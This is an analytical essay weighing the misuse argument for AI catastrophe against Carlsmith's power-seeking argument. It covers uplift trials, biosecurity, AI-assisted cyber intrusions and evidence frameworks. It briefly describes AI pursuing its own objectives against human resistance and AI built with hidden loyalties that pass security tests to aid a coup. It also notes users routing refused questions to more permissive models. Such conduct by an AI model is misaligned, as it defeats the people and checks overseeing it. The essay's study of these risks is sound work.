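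The arguments differ less in the breadth of ability they assume than talk of AGI usually suggests. Carlsmith's systems must be able to plan and to understand how people hold power, but they only have to beat the best humans at "some set of tasks". He says explicitly that they need not outperform people in every area that matters strategically. Someone who doubts AGI only because they think no machine will soon match humans at everything can't reject Carlsmith's argument on that basis. They would also have to doubt that AI systems will pursue objectives of their own, or that such systems could overcome human resistance.

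Carlsmith does not present his argument as a rival to the misuse argument either. In a footnote, he sets aside the ways AI could empower human actors because he wants to examine one specific worry.

### How much the shorter list is worth

An argument with fewer premises has fewer ways to fail. Suppose, for illustration, that every premise has an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others. Carlsmith's six premises then have a 26% chance of all being true, and the misuse argument's four have a 41% chance. Hardly anyone denies that some people want to cause mass harm, so a reader might treat that premise as certain, which would raise the misuse argument's chance to 51%. On these figures, before considering any evidence, the misuse argument is about twice as likely to succeed as Carlsmith's.

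Carlsmith warns against judging an argument by its number of premises. People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to lower the overall probability, but a short list can hide several claims inside one premise. In an appendix, he condenses his own argument into three premises and still arrives at a probability of about 5%.

Each of the four premises of the misuse argument combines several claims. Someone must want to cause mass harm, prefer a biological or cyber attack to a gun or a bomb, and persist through months of work. Lack of skill must be what stops them, and lack of money, materials or secrecy must not be enough to stop them anyway. For AI to supply the skill, a model must have it, the person must get past the developer's safeguards or find a model without any, and they must understand the help well enough to use it. For defences to fail, the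 authorities must miss the preparations and the response must come too late to prevent mass casualties. If these ten claims were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, there would be only an 11% chance that all of them were true. Carlsmith's premises would split in the same way, since his first alone lists three properties, so the comparison between the two arguments depends mostly on how finely each writer divides them.

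Independence is also a poor assumption. Carlsmith can multiply his probabilities even though his premises are related, because he estimates each one assuming the earlier ones are true. The misuse premises listed above have no such conditions. If each has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true could be anywhere from 20%, if no two are ever false together, to 80%, if they are always true or false together.

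Links between the premises could raise or lower the figure. AI that supplies skill may also lead more people to try, as Righetti assumed when he doubled the graduates' rate of attempts. But a model that can find software flaws for attackers can also find them for the people who fix them, so defences may improve as the skill premise comes true.

Much of the misuse argument's remaining advantage comes from its weaker conclusion. Humanity could recover from mass casualties, whereas Carlsmith uses his fifth and sixth premises to establish a permanent loss. Without them, his argument would have four premises, like the misuse argument, and would conclude only that AI systems cause around $1 trillion of damage.

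The misuse argument also needs more assumptions when it is extended to permanent catastrophe. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, assumes "transformative" AI from the start in its overview of existential risks from people's use of AI. The overview lists biological weapons and cyber attacks as near-term concerns, partly because the barriers to their spread are falling. It also lists autonomous drones, automated military command and, in the long term, nanoweapons and weapons in orbit. Someone who doubts AGI will probably doubt much of that list too.

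A better reason to find the misuse argument more convincing is that people can test parts of it now, which also makes it easier to refute. Researchers can measure whether a chatbot helps a novice, and investigators can record what attackers do with AI. By contrast, the systems Carlsmith's argument describes did not exist when he wrote it.

### Marcus on power and access

The best-known doubters of AGI accept less of the biological argument than their essay titles suggest. One is Gary Marcus, a scientist and entrepreneur who has long criticised large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. His March 2023 essay *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* explained why he had signed an open letter of concern about AI while still believing that language models were an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI.

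Marcus argued that "the critical variable is not intelligence but power", which often means access. A fool with the codes for nuclear weapons could in principle destroy the world. He therefore worried about "Mediocre AI", which is unreliable but widely used and increasingly connected to other software. His example was Adept, a company that had just raised $350 million to let language models operate almost any program.

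Marcus worries about two dangers that the field has separate terms for. An unreliable system with too much access can do damage that nobody intended. Criminals can also use the system to do harm deliberately, and Marcus quotes Europol, the European Union's police agency, on phishing, fraud, impersonation and help with financing terrorism. Only the criminal use is misuse in the sense of the four premises.

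Marcus also suggests that language models could make terrorism more effective and that this, perhaps combined with AI-generated propaganda, might lead to nuclear war or the deliberate spread of a disease worse than covid-19. He does not argue that a chatbot would teach anyone to produce a pathogen. He says that nobody has any idea how likely these outcomes are and describes a 1% figure he had posted on Twitter as only a thought experiment, but he insists that the chance is not zero.

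Marcus's low opinion of language models makes the misuse argument easier for him to accept for fraud than for biology. An unreliable model is still useful to a fraudster, who can send thousands of messages and lose almost nothing when most of them fail. But a novice in a laboratory who follows one confident, wrong answer may waste months without learning what went wrong. Anyone who doubts AGI because current models make things up therefore has some reason to doubt the skill premise too.

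By 2026 Marcus was still separating real risks from what he called end-of-the-world fantasies. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, had told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that humanity might not exist in five years. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) replied that machines were not trying to take over the world and would not be any time soon. He presumed that superintelligence would come eventually, but complained that nobody had seriously explained how it would lead to everyone's death. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* quotes him calling Coxon's account of thinking inside the companies "disconcerting (and plausible)" while disagreeing about the timing.

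### Narayanan and Kapoor on misuse

A Wired article by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, *Worry About Misuse of AI, Not Superintelligence* (2024), seems from its title to endorse the misuse argument, but it uses "misuse" very broadly. Its examples include lawyers who filed court documents containing cases that ChatGPT had invented, sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift, software that claims to judge job candidates from video interviews, and the Dutch tax authority's algorithm, which wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. The lawyers and the tax officials did not set out to harm anyone. The deepfakes come closest to misuse as researchers on uplift define it, and the article discusses neither biological weapons nor cyber attacks. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* similarly contrasts rogue superintelligence with mass surveillance, disinformation and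 military misuse, in which the people using AI are often governments.

Narayanan and Kapoor gave their fuller view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in control of it. Like Marcus, they think that power, the ability to change one's environment, matters more than intelligence. They use this idea to explain why a very capable system can be safe, rather than why a mediocre one can be dangerous, as Marcus does. They describe loss of control as a two-step process: AI systems become more capable, and then their capabilities give them power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the first step to continue but think people can prevent the second with familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may access.

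"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system acts disastrously against its developer's or user's intent, by far the most speculative risk it discusses. A risk is speculative in this sense if the true risk may be zero and further research could settle the matter. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course or not, and better measurements resolved the question. The paper does not count nuclear war as speculative, because no amount of measurement now would reveal whether it will happen.

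Narayanan and Kapoor write that "the risk of bioweapons is real" and that bioterrorists will probably find some use for language models. But they argue that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, since information about such weapons is already online. They also expect existing defences, such as restrictions on dangerous materials and equipment, to work against attackers who use AI. Of the four premises, they accept that some people intend harm, doubt that AI adds much skill beyond what the internet offers, and reject the claim that defences will fall behind.

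Narayanan and Kapoor's point about defences is weak because a defence can stop the same share of attackers and still let more attacks through when AI increases the number of attempts. Suppose controls on materials stop 95% of the people who reach that stage. If 20 people reach it, one gets past on average, but if AI helps 200 people reach it, ten do. They would be right if AI added few serious attempts or if governments tightened the controls as attempts increased. Their comparison with the internet is a claim about uplift, which controlled trials can test.

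They are more conditional about cyber attacks. They argue that automated tools for finding software flaws have tended to help defenders, who can search their own systems first, and that restricting those tools would be counterproductive unless the balance between attackers and defenders changes. This fits their general preference for putting the main defences outside the model.

They would also reject the arithmetic that made the shorter argument look stronger. Narayanan and Kapoor say that nobody can base a probability of AI catastrophe on a record of similar events or a precise model, so such estimates are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. This objection applies to Righetti's figures as well as Carlsmith's. It is weaker against a trial that measures how much a chatbot helps a novice, because the researchers can count successes.

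Narayanan and Kapoor have doubts about superintelligence but take misuse seriously, and they name terrorism and cyberwarfare among their concerns. However, they write that if AI is a normal technology, then inequality, job losses, the decline of the free press and similar harms become far more important than the catastrophic risks. They do not conclude that AI-enabled pandemics should be a priority of AI policy.

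By late 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan were giving more weight to rapid progress. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and want to measure progress towards it. They still think the pace of human and organisational change will limit how quickly AI has effects, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence.

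Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. Anyone who agrees cannot count on keeping such models away from attackers. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor rejected the premise that these models supply dangerous skills, but if it is true, preventing harm will depend almost entirely on whether defences keep pace.

### Narrow skill and the catastrophic case

*AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, an article on the news site Transformer, accepts that misuse could be catastrophic without AGI. It argues that a malicious expert could develop a new biological weapon with a model that is powerful only in biology. It makes the same point about large-scale cyber attacks, and about helping non-experts build a dirty bomb, a device that spreads radioactive material. The article addresses people who doubt AGI but doesn't share their doubts, and says that AGI poses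 "unique and terrifying risks of its own". Nathaniel Sharadin, a philosopher quoted in HKU Bulletin's *The Threat of Harm*, also calls biological misuse "the most obvious example" of what worries him. His reason is that AI systems are more capable than people understand, which someone sceptical of AGI would be unlikely to argue.

AI models have exceeded humans in some areas while lagging well behind in others, so Transformer predicts that the first society-wide dangers will come from systems that are "superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else". It also says that loss of control does depend on AGI, a stronger condition than Carlsmith's premises require.

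The article's biological example concerns an expert who wants to make something new, so it doesn't assume that lack of skill stops many would-be attackers. An expert already has most of the skill, and the model would extend what they could do. Sandbrink associated this danger with biological design tools, and someone who doubts AGI can accept it without believing that a chatbot could train a beginner. But this danger involves far fewer people, so the argument depends more on how much worse the new weapon would be than on the number of attackers.

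Transformer sums up its point by saying that a toddler with a gun can still be deadly. The comparison works for a finished weapon, which takes almost no skill to fire. But a model's help with virology is closer to advice on building a gun, which the user still has to build.

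## The case that the danger is overstated

Many sceptics say that a model that can only give advice is of little value to attackers, because advice usually isn't what they lack. Others doubt that a chatbot's advice is much better than what attackers could find on the internet, or that more than a handful of people would want to use it for mass murder. Some critics of the AI industry think the subject draws attention away from harm that armed forces already do with AI.

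### Materials, practice and the record of failed programmes

Making a biological weapon requires equipment, biological material and hands-on skill, none of which a chatbot provides. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) contrasts this with hacking, which relies on information that costs almost nothing to copy. The specialised materials needed for a biological attack are expensive and hard to handle on a large scale, and suppliers and authorities monitor them.

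The usual historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, which had money, premises and university-trained scientists. In the early 1990s the cult tried to make botulinum toxin and anthrax, and released what it had made in and around Tokyo, with no known deaths. It then turned to a chemical weapon, sarin, and killed more than a dozen people with it on the Tokyo subway in March 1995.

The cult's failures with biological weapons only partly support the sceptics' view that money and information are not enough. As Sandbrink pointed out, the cult's lead scientist apparently misunderstood something that ChatGPT could explain, and also failed at a procedure despite having the instructions. The cult therefore lacked both knowledge and practical skill, and nobody can tell whether it would have succeeded with only one of them.

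States have had far greater resources. Biopreparat, which ran much of the Soviet Union's biological weapons work, employed thousands of researchers. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) quotes scientists from the Soviet programme who said that anyone familiar with bacterial genetics "knows how complicated it is to produce a new strain". However, an attacker might settle for an existing agent. The paper, adapting a 2018 National Academies report, rates the barrier to entry as high for a newly created pathogen but only medium for some existing ones.

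Secrecy may also explain some of the Soviet difficulty. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), most Biopreparat researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science. People who don't know what they are working on can't easily pool their knowledge, a problem that one person using an AI assistant that has broad knowledge would not face.

In October 2026, Jia, Bostock and Mak, scientists at the biosecurity research organisation SecureBio, replied to the argument from tacit knowledge. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), they object that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, that learning to run a procedure in order and recognise common faults takes weeks to months, and that diagnosing an undocumented failure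 takes years of experience. Sandbrink classified tacit knowledge by why it is hard to write down, but Jia and colleagues think it matters more how long each skill takes to learn and whether an attacker needs it. They say that the simplest path to misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills.

The scientists have good evidence that such skills are common. American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, some 7,500 students enter the iGEM synthetic biology competition each year, and teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. But most of these people had teachers or fellow enthusiasts, and none was making a weapon. Readers have to trust the scientists' judgement, drawn from about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, that the simplest path needs nothing more than these skills, because the scientists could hardly publish the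 details.

The reply also creates a problem for the uplift argument. If people can easily acquire basic laboratory skill without AI, then AI adds little by teaching it, and something else must explain why the many people who already have it don't carry out attacks. AI might still help by catching a beginner's mistakes or shortening the months of practice. Chatbots failed to help novices in a 2025 laboratory trial, but that doesn't settle whether AI can help in these ways, because the models often gave wrong advice, as Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026).

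Even if attackers can learn the skills, they still need the materials. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina leaves open how much of the barrier is knowledge and how much is practical skill, access to equipment and time for repeated attempts. She writes that AI helps mainly with knowledge. This describes a novice's position well, but trained scientists may already have the skill and equipment. Anthropic reports that one grant application a user wrote with Claude described access to high-containment facilities and planned work with live viruses. For such a user, knowledge and time could well be the scarce resources.

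### What models add to the internet

The argument about marginal risk is that even useful advice matters little if people could already get it elsewhere. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this into a procedure for judging claims about open-weight models. They ask an analyst to:

1. name the threat, the likely attackers and their resources
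2. describe the risk that exists without open models
3. describe the existing defences
4. give evidence that open models add to the risk
5. consider how easily defenders could adapt
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of different kinds of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. The study on biology, for example, showed that an open model could give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but the same information was available online. They said an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but it cannot by itself show that open models have made the world more dangerous.

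When Kapoor and colleagues applied the procedure to faked sexual images of real people, they found a considerable marginal risk, because open models let non-experts produce images of a chosen person far more easily than older software did, and victims had already suffered. They judged the marginal risk of automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers had used automated tools for years, defenders could run the same tools on their own systems first, and no malicious users were known to have succeeded at this with open models.

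They also said the low rating assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would use them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Those assumptions look much less safe now. Anthropic describes criminals and a Russian espionage group using AI at nearly every stage of an intrusion, and concludes that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* rated the skill and resources needed for a large-scale cyber attack as very high, and that rating is out of date too. But the attackers in these cases used Claude, which is not an open-weight model, so the cases don't show how much open models have added.

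Peppin and colleagues asked the same question about biology at the end of 2024. They found two trials with a proper comparison and clearly reported results. In the first, the research organisation RAND randomly assigned 45 participants, working in groups, to plan a biological attack with the internet alone or with the internet and a language model. The groups with the model did not produce significantly better plans. OpenAI's trial had 100 participants, half of them with doctorates in biology, and also found no statistically significant uplift. Anthropic had reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model, but without enough detail for outsiders to judge the result. Peppin and colleagues concluded that existing models did not meaningfully increase the risk and that biological harm from AI was a future risk rather than an immediate threat.

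A small trial that finds no statistically significant effect is weak evidence of safety. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI triples the success rate at a task from 10% to 30%. A trial with 22 people in each group would, more often than not, fail to find a statistically significant difference. Both trials also scored plans and answers, and nobody attempted laboratory work.

Newer models have made parts of the review out of date. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* has since reported large gains for novices on biology tasks done at a computer. Anthropic says its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it can no longer give that assurance about its current models. That statement reflects lost confidence rather than measured uplift, but it removes one reason for treating the danger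 as distant. Peppin and colleagues also expected the risk to be confined mainly to states and experts because biological design tools are hard to use. In GovAI's weekend test, a non-expert used a coding agent to work on such a tool, which weakens that claim for the computational part of the work.

Their main complaint still holds. They wanted research on every step from idea to release, and there is little evidence on whether better information leads to success at the later, physical steps. Anthropic itself does not present its 2026 biology cases as evidence that an AI-assisted attack is imminent.

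One of those cases also illustrates marginal risk. The operator of a covert service for life scientists programmed it so that questions Claude would refuse went to another company's more permissive model. How much Claude added for these users therefore depended on which questions competing models would answer.

### How few attackers are enough

A person with the skill, the materials and a helpful model would still have to want to kill a great many people. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of high estimates of existential risk, and others argue that very few people do. Most violent groups have political aims and need to keep their supporters, and a contagious disease could kill those supporters too. Aum Shinrikyo is the standard counterexample, but it is hard to name another group with similar aims and resources.

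People who worry about misuse reply that very few attackers may be enough, and Righetti's estimates illustrate this. Without AI, about 200,000 of the world's science and engineering graduates could make a virus as complex as influenza. Righetti assumes 0.03 attempts a year per million capable graduates, which gives one attempt in roughly 170 years. With AI coaching, 2.2 million graduates could do it, and Righetti assumes that their rate of attempts doubles. Attempts would then rise 22-fold, to one every seven or eight years, even though almost nobody wants to do this and only about one capable graduate in 17 million would try in any given year.

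A sceptic can fairly answer that the rate of attempts is largely a guess and is hard to check against history. No one is known to have deliberately started a pandemic in the past 50 years. But even if the chance had been 6% every year, there would have been nearly a 5% chance of seeing none in that time. The record can therefore rule out a very high yearly risk, but not Righetti's estimates of 0.15% without AI and 1% with it.

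Estimates of how many people are already capable also differ widely. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. Righetti's inputs imply that about 430,000 people have the ability to make the virus without AI, regardless of their access to materials. These are the 200,000 graduates, about 30,000 laboratory biologists and about 200,000 other people. A larger figure favours the sceptics in one respect, because if hundreds of thousands of people could already make the virus and none has, very few must want to, or something other than skill must be stopping them.

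Recent cases of suspicious biological work are weak evidence of how many people want to cause mass death. Portside's article introduces Anthropic's five cases as people "trying to use AI to do harm", but Anthropic says the users were working scientists and does not assert that they meant any harm. The cases are more relevant to a weakness in the sceptics' argument, which is that sceptics treat the attacker as an individual who wants mass death. States have built biological weapons for use in war or as a deterrent, and most of Biopreparat's researchers didn't know they were contributing to a weapon. So a weapon can be built without many people wanting a massacre, and someone else may later use it, steal it or release it by accident.

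### The charge that the focus serves developers

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, objects more to the choice of subject than to the estimates. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue that a fixation on hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons has hidden how armed forces already use AI for surveillance and target selection. They cite Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, systems used in Gaza that they link to a heavy civilian death toll. None is a general-purpose model, but Khlaaf and colleagues see them as a precedent because companies are now proposing commercial models for similar work.

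Khlaaf and colleagues also think the fixation on weapons of mass destruction has produced the wrong policies. Governments considered limits based on computing power and restrictions on releasing models' parameters. Neither would keep personal data out of the training sets of commercial models, and Khlaaf and colleagues fear that an adversary could use models trained on that data to identify and track people. The computing thresholds they criticised in President Biden's order are no longer in force, but their point about personal data still applies.

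Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, also object that AI companies now both estimate the risk of AI and decide how much of it to accept. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found the analysis of nuclear risk. Starr held that in a democracy a technologist's role ends with estimating the risk, and that the public and its representatives decide how much to accept. Khlaaf and West accuse the companies of using speculative existential risks and a supposed arms race with China to justify rapid military adoption of AI at lower safety standards.

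A company that sets its own capability threshold decides for everyone else how much risk is acceptable, and the answer depends heavily on the standard used. Righetti's estimate of 12,000 added deaths a year comes to about 1.5 per million people worldwide. As a rough comparison, Starr recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of 100 deaths per million people a year, and by that standard the added risk from AI coaching would be easily tolerable. But risk analysts also use a separate measure for single events that kill many people at once, and a public with recent memories of a pandemic could reasonably demand a much stricter limit.

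Developers have responded to such criticism more by changing what they investigate than by arguing against it. Anthropic now includes surveillance and conventional weapons among the seven kinds of misuse it looks for, and describes six weapons-related cases in China, Russia and Yemen. It has also begun testing whether its models can locate people from fragments of information and help engineer drones that hit moving targets. Anthropic has in effect conceded much of what Khlaaf and colleagues said about neglected uses. But the people in these cases were breaking the company's rules, whereas much of the criticism concerns armed forces that adopt commercial models with the developer's cooperation. The company also still decides what counts as misuse, and one of its seven categories is distillation, in which someone trains a rival model on Claude's outputs.

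Developers may benefit from the focus on weapons of mass destruction, which is a good reason to discount warnings that come without evidence, such as Amodei's 2023 testimony, and to want outsiders to run the tests. But a company can profit from a true warning, so the benefit has no bearing on whether a model can help someone make such a weapon.

### What should count as evidence

Much of this disagreement comes from people using the wrong kind of evidence for the question they are trying to answer. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) sorts the evidence on whether people will misuse a general-purpose system into three stages.

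| Stage | Question | Typical evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Can the system do this at all? | Attempts by human testers or other AI models to get harmful help | If testers fail, they may not have tried hard enough |
| Performance | How well, reliably and cheaply does it work compared with other tools? | Exams, experiments, cost estimates | Results may not apply to real attackers |
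| Observed use | Do people use it this way? | Company monitoring, journalism, incident records | Secret use goes undetected, and habits change |

At the last stage, Goldstein and Sastry recommend asking who uses the system, how often, and for exactly what purpose. Analysts often guess wrong. In the 1980s, American officials feared that publishing encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into US networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide from the police.

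Soice and colleagues' classroom exercise had no comparison group, and is evidence only that a chatbot could plausibly help someone produce a dangerous pathogen. The RAND and OpenAI trials measure performance, as do biology exams for models. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a review of how far such measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk.

Most of the users observed have not been the novices described in the standard argument. In Anthropic's five cases, scientists used Claude to plan studies, analyse data and write grant applications. One user had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire application, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design, in about an hour. Anthropic's filters had confined another user to its weakest models, and the company judged the help that user got mainly clerical. When the company searched 30 days of activity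 linked to adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

These findings show that the safeguards were a poor match for the users. Anthropic had designed its biological filter mainly to keep novices away from known weapons, and two of the five projects, both on toxins, went ahead largely unimpeded. But the cases can't show that novices aren't trying, because Anthropic sees only its own service, and someone who runs an open-weight model at home may leave no record with any developer.

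It would also be unwise to wait for observed use to settle the question of pandemics, because only an actual attack would convince every sceptic. Peppin and colleagues quote Carl Sagan's maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. That is a good rule for deciding what to believe, but a government choosing safeguards has to act on plausibility and performance, and allow for how much a trial differs from a real attack.

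The evidence on cyber attacks has gone further. One worry is that criminals will use AI agents to break into companies and steal data. For the performance stage, Goldstein and Sastry suggest comparing the system with existing hacking software, one skilled person using that software, or a large team, depending on the threat. The evidence of observed use includes completed crimes. Anthropic reports that one suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, collected credentials for more than 40 organisations' accounts in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

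Here the intent and the harm are clear, but how much AI helped is not. ShinyHunters is known for several large thefts, and there is no comparison group of similar criminals working without AI. Anthropic judges that a year earlier such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators, but that is an informed opinion, not a measurement. Anthropic also selected its most notable cases, so they do not show how common such attacks are. Goldstein and Sastry wrote mainly about people using AI systems, not about systems that act largely by themselves. In most of the operations Anthropic describes, AI agents carried out or coordinated the intrusion, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

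## The case that the danger lies in general capability

The sceptics' objection that attackers seldom lack advice applies to AI used as a reference book. In most of the intrusions that Anthropic described, criminals used AI agents more like staff. Some critics of uplift testing think attackers will generally use AI this way. If they are right, testing a model's knowledge one subject at a time, such as virology or software flaws, would miss much of what a broadly capable assistant could do for an attacker, because much of any attack is ordinary work.

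Their view also affects whether the misuse argument needs to assume AGI. If dangerous skill is a separate body of knowledge, developers can test for it and perhaps remove it while keeping the rest of the model. If it comes with general skill in reasoning and coding, each better assistant is also more useful to attackers, whatever its developer meant to train.

### What an assistant adds across a whole project

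WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a widely used test of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Its designers chose questions close to dangerous knowledge but left out the most sensitive material, so that the test would not help an attacker. According to *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but a high scorer "may still lack the reasoning ability to combine the knowledge" into the steps needed to make a weapon.

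Scores on the test also seem to have stopped reflecting progress. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists a score of 76.5% on the chemistry questions, plus or minus about four points, for Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from 2025. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists 78.2% for GLM-5.3, the best of a newer group of models. The test setups may differ between the two reports. But AI systems became far better at long tasks over the same period, and a multiple-choice chemistry test could hardly measure that.

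Planning is the clearest omission. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) were most concerned that Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, could combine separate steps into a complete attack. A test with one question per step would have missed this ability.

Troubleshooting is another general skill. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes a test in which the model was asked to rebuild a machine part from a drawing but was given no way to view it. The model wrote its own program to extract the shapes from the raw image data, then rebuilt the part. It succeeded repeatedly, while no competing model with the same setup succeeded in five attempts. The skill is not dangerous in itself, but it would help anyone stuck in the middle of a technical project. Companies pick flattering examples for product launches, so this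 one doesn't show how often the model is this resourceful.

Much of the remaining work is administrative. The WMDP chemistry questions cover procurement, but answering them is a small part of managing a budget, corresponding with suppliers and tracking deliveries. A project may also need what Sandbrink called communal knowledge, which no single specialist has.

The persistence of AI agents may matter less than it seems. People abandon long projects when they are tired or discouraged, whereas an agent can be restarted as often as its user likes, but more attempts add little once the model has no new approaches to try. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes a test of turning known software flaws into attacks, with 16 milestones for each flaw. Telling the model to keep trying whenever it stopped early raised its average only from 9.62 milestones to 10.14.

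In biology, Anthropic expects AI models to pose the most substantial risks when they can do long, autonomous research tasks, and says that Opus 5 still has important limitations in such tasks. Anthropic is therefore worried about both a model's knowledge of biology and its ability to pursue an open-ended problem.

An AI assistant can also replace accomplices who might refuse to help or might report the plot to the police. Suppose, using invented figures, that each accomplice has a 5% chance of doing either. The chance that none of them does is 36% with 20 accomplices and 86% with three. Needing fewer people helps the plotters, even if the assistant does the work no better than the people it replaces.

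An AI system may refuse too, and Anthropic reports that Opus 5 cooperates with misuse less than any other model it tested. But unlike human accomplices, who each decide for themselves, copies of one model tend to behave alike, so a person who gets around the safeguards on one copy can probably get around them on the rest. A human accomplice might also tell a neighbour about the plan, which an AI system wouldn't do, although a developer may notice what its own customers are doing.

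The argument is weakest where the work is physical. Sandberg and Nelson's risk chain implies that if the hardest step in a biological attack is manual, better planning and paperwork would raise the overall chance of success only slightly. Attackers can also hire people for ordinary work without telling them the purpose. General help therefore matters most for attacks carried out entirely on computers and for plots that need many knowing participants.

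### Why skilled people may gain first

If AI fills gaps in people's skills, the people with the fewest gaps should be the first to become capable of an attack. Some biosecurity researchers conclude that trials with novices would reveal the danger only after more skilled people had become capable.

The reasoning is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a project has ten steps. A person always succeeds at the steps they know, and a model gets them through each of the others with some fixed probability. These invented figures show their chance of finishing:

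| Chance that the model gets the user through an unfamiliar step | Specialist missing one step | Scientist from a related field missing three | Novice missing all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 70% | 34% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 90% | 73% | 35% |

With the 70% model, a trial with 80 assisted novices would produce about two successes, too few to distinguish reliably from none. But the specialist's chance would already have risen from zero to 70%. A developer that strengthened its safeguards only after novices succeeded would act too late to stop people with partial training.

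Known attackers resemble the trained people in the table more than the novice. Aum Shinrikyo's lead scientist was a virologist working with bacteria. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. The anthrax case also limits the argument, because a specialist who already has all the skills needs no help from AI. The largest early gains should go to people with only some of the skills, such as a biologist who has never worked with viruses.

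The table exaggerates the specialist's advantage in one respect, because it treats every unfamiliar step as equally easy for the model. The one step a specialist can't do is probably among the hardest, and a model may still fail at it long after it can teach a beginner the basics. Specialists can also ask colleagues instead of a model. However, they ask better questions and notice wrong answers, and experts with AI help have already outscored experts without it in some planning exercises.

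The people AI helps first don't necessarily add the most danger. On Righetti's estimates, AI coaching would add about 0.13 attempts a year by science and engineering graduates. It would add only about 0.01 by laboratory biologists, who are much scarcer, if their rate of attempts stayed the same. Tests with experts can therefore give early warning, but an estimate of total harm has to include novices.

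Experts are harder to test because their experience varies so much. One biologist may have two years of laboratory practice and another twenty, so in a small trial, chance differences between the groups could hide the effect of the AI system. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing each expert's performance on one task with AI and a similar task without it, and by varying which comes first.

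### Seizing power with AI labour

The most serious application of the argument about accomplices is in politics. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, points out that anyone seizing power has needed many others to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the government running, and any of them can refuse. If AI systems could do this work, a small group or even one person could seize power without other people's support.

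Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen:

- Political or military leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- Leaders of an AI project could build systems with a hidden loyalty to themselves, which pass security tests and later help with a coup.
- A few officials or executives could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it for strategy, persuasion, cyber attacks and weapons development until they were strong enough to take over.

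Leaders plotting to replace their staff with loyal AI systems would need those systems to draft orders, check accounts and supervise other systems. The systems wouldn't need to know how to make a weapon, and testing their knowledge of pathogens would not measure whether they could do this work. Unlike the novices in the usual uplift argument, the plotters are few and already hold power. They may also control the AI system themselves, so screening customers would not stop them.

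Using AI to stage a coup is misuse, but this scenario depends on something close to AGI. Davidson and colleagues write about AI that is more broadly capable than humans. Someone who doubts AGI could accept only a weaker version of the argument, in which AI reduces the number of willing people a coup needs. Office work is easier to automate than infantry, and soldiers can refuse to take part as long as a coup needs them.

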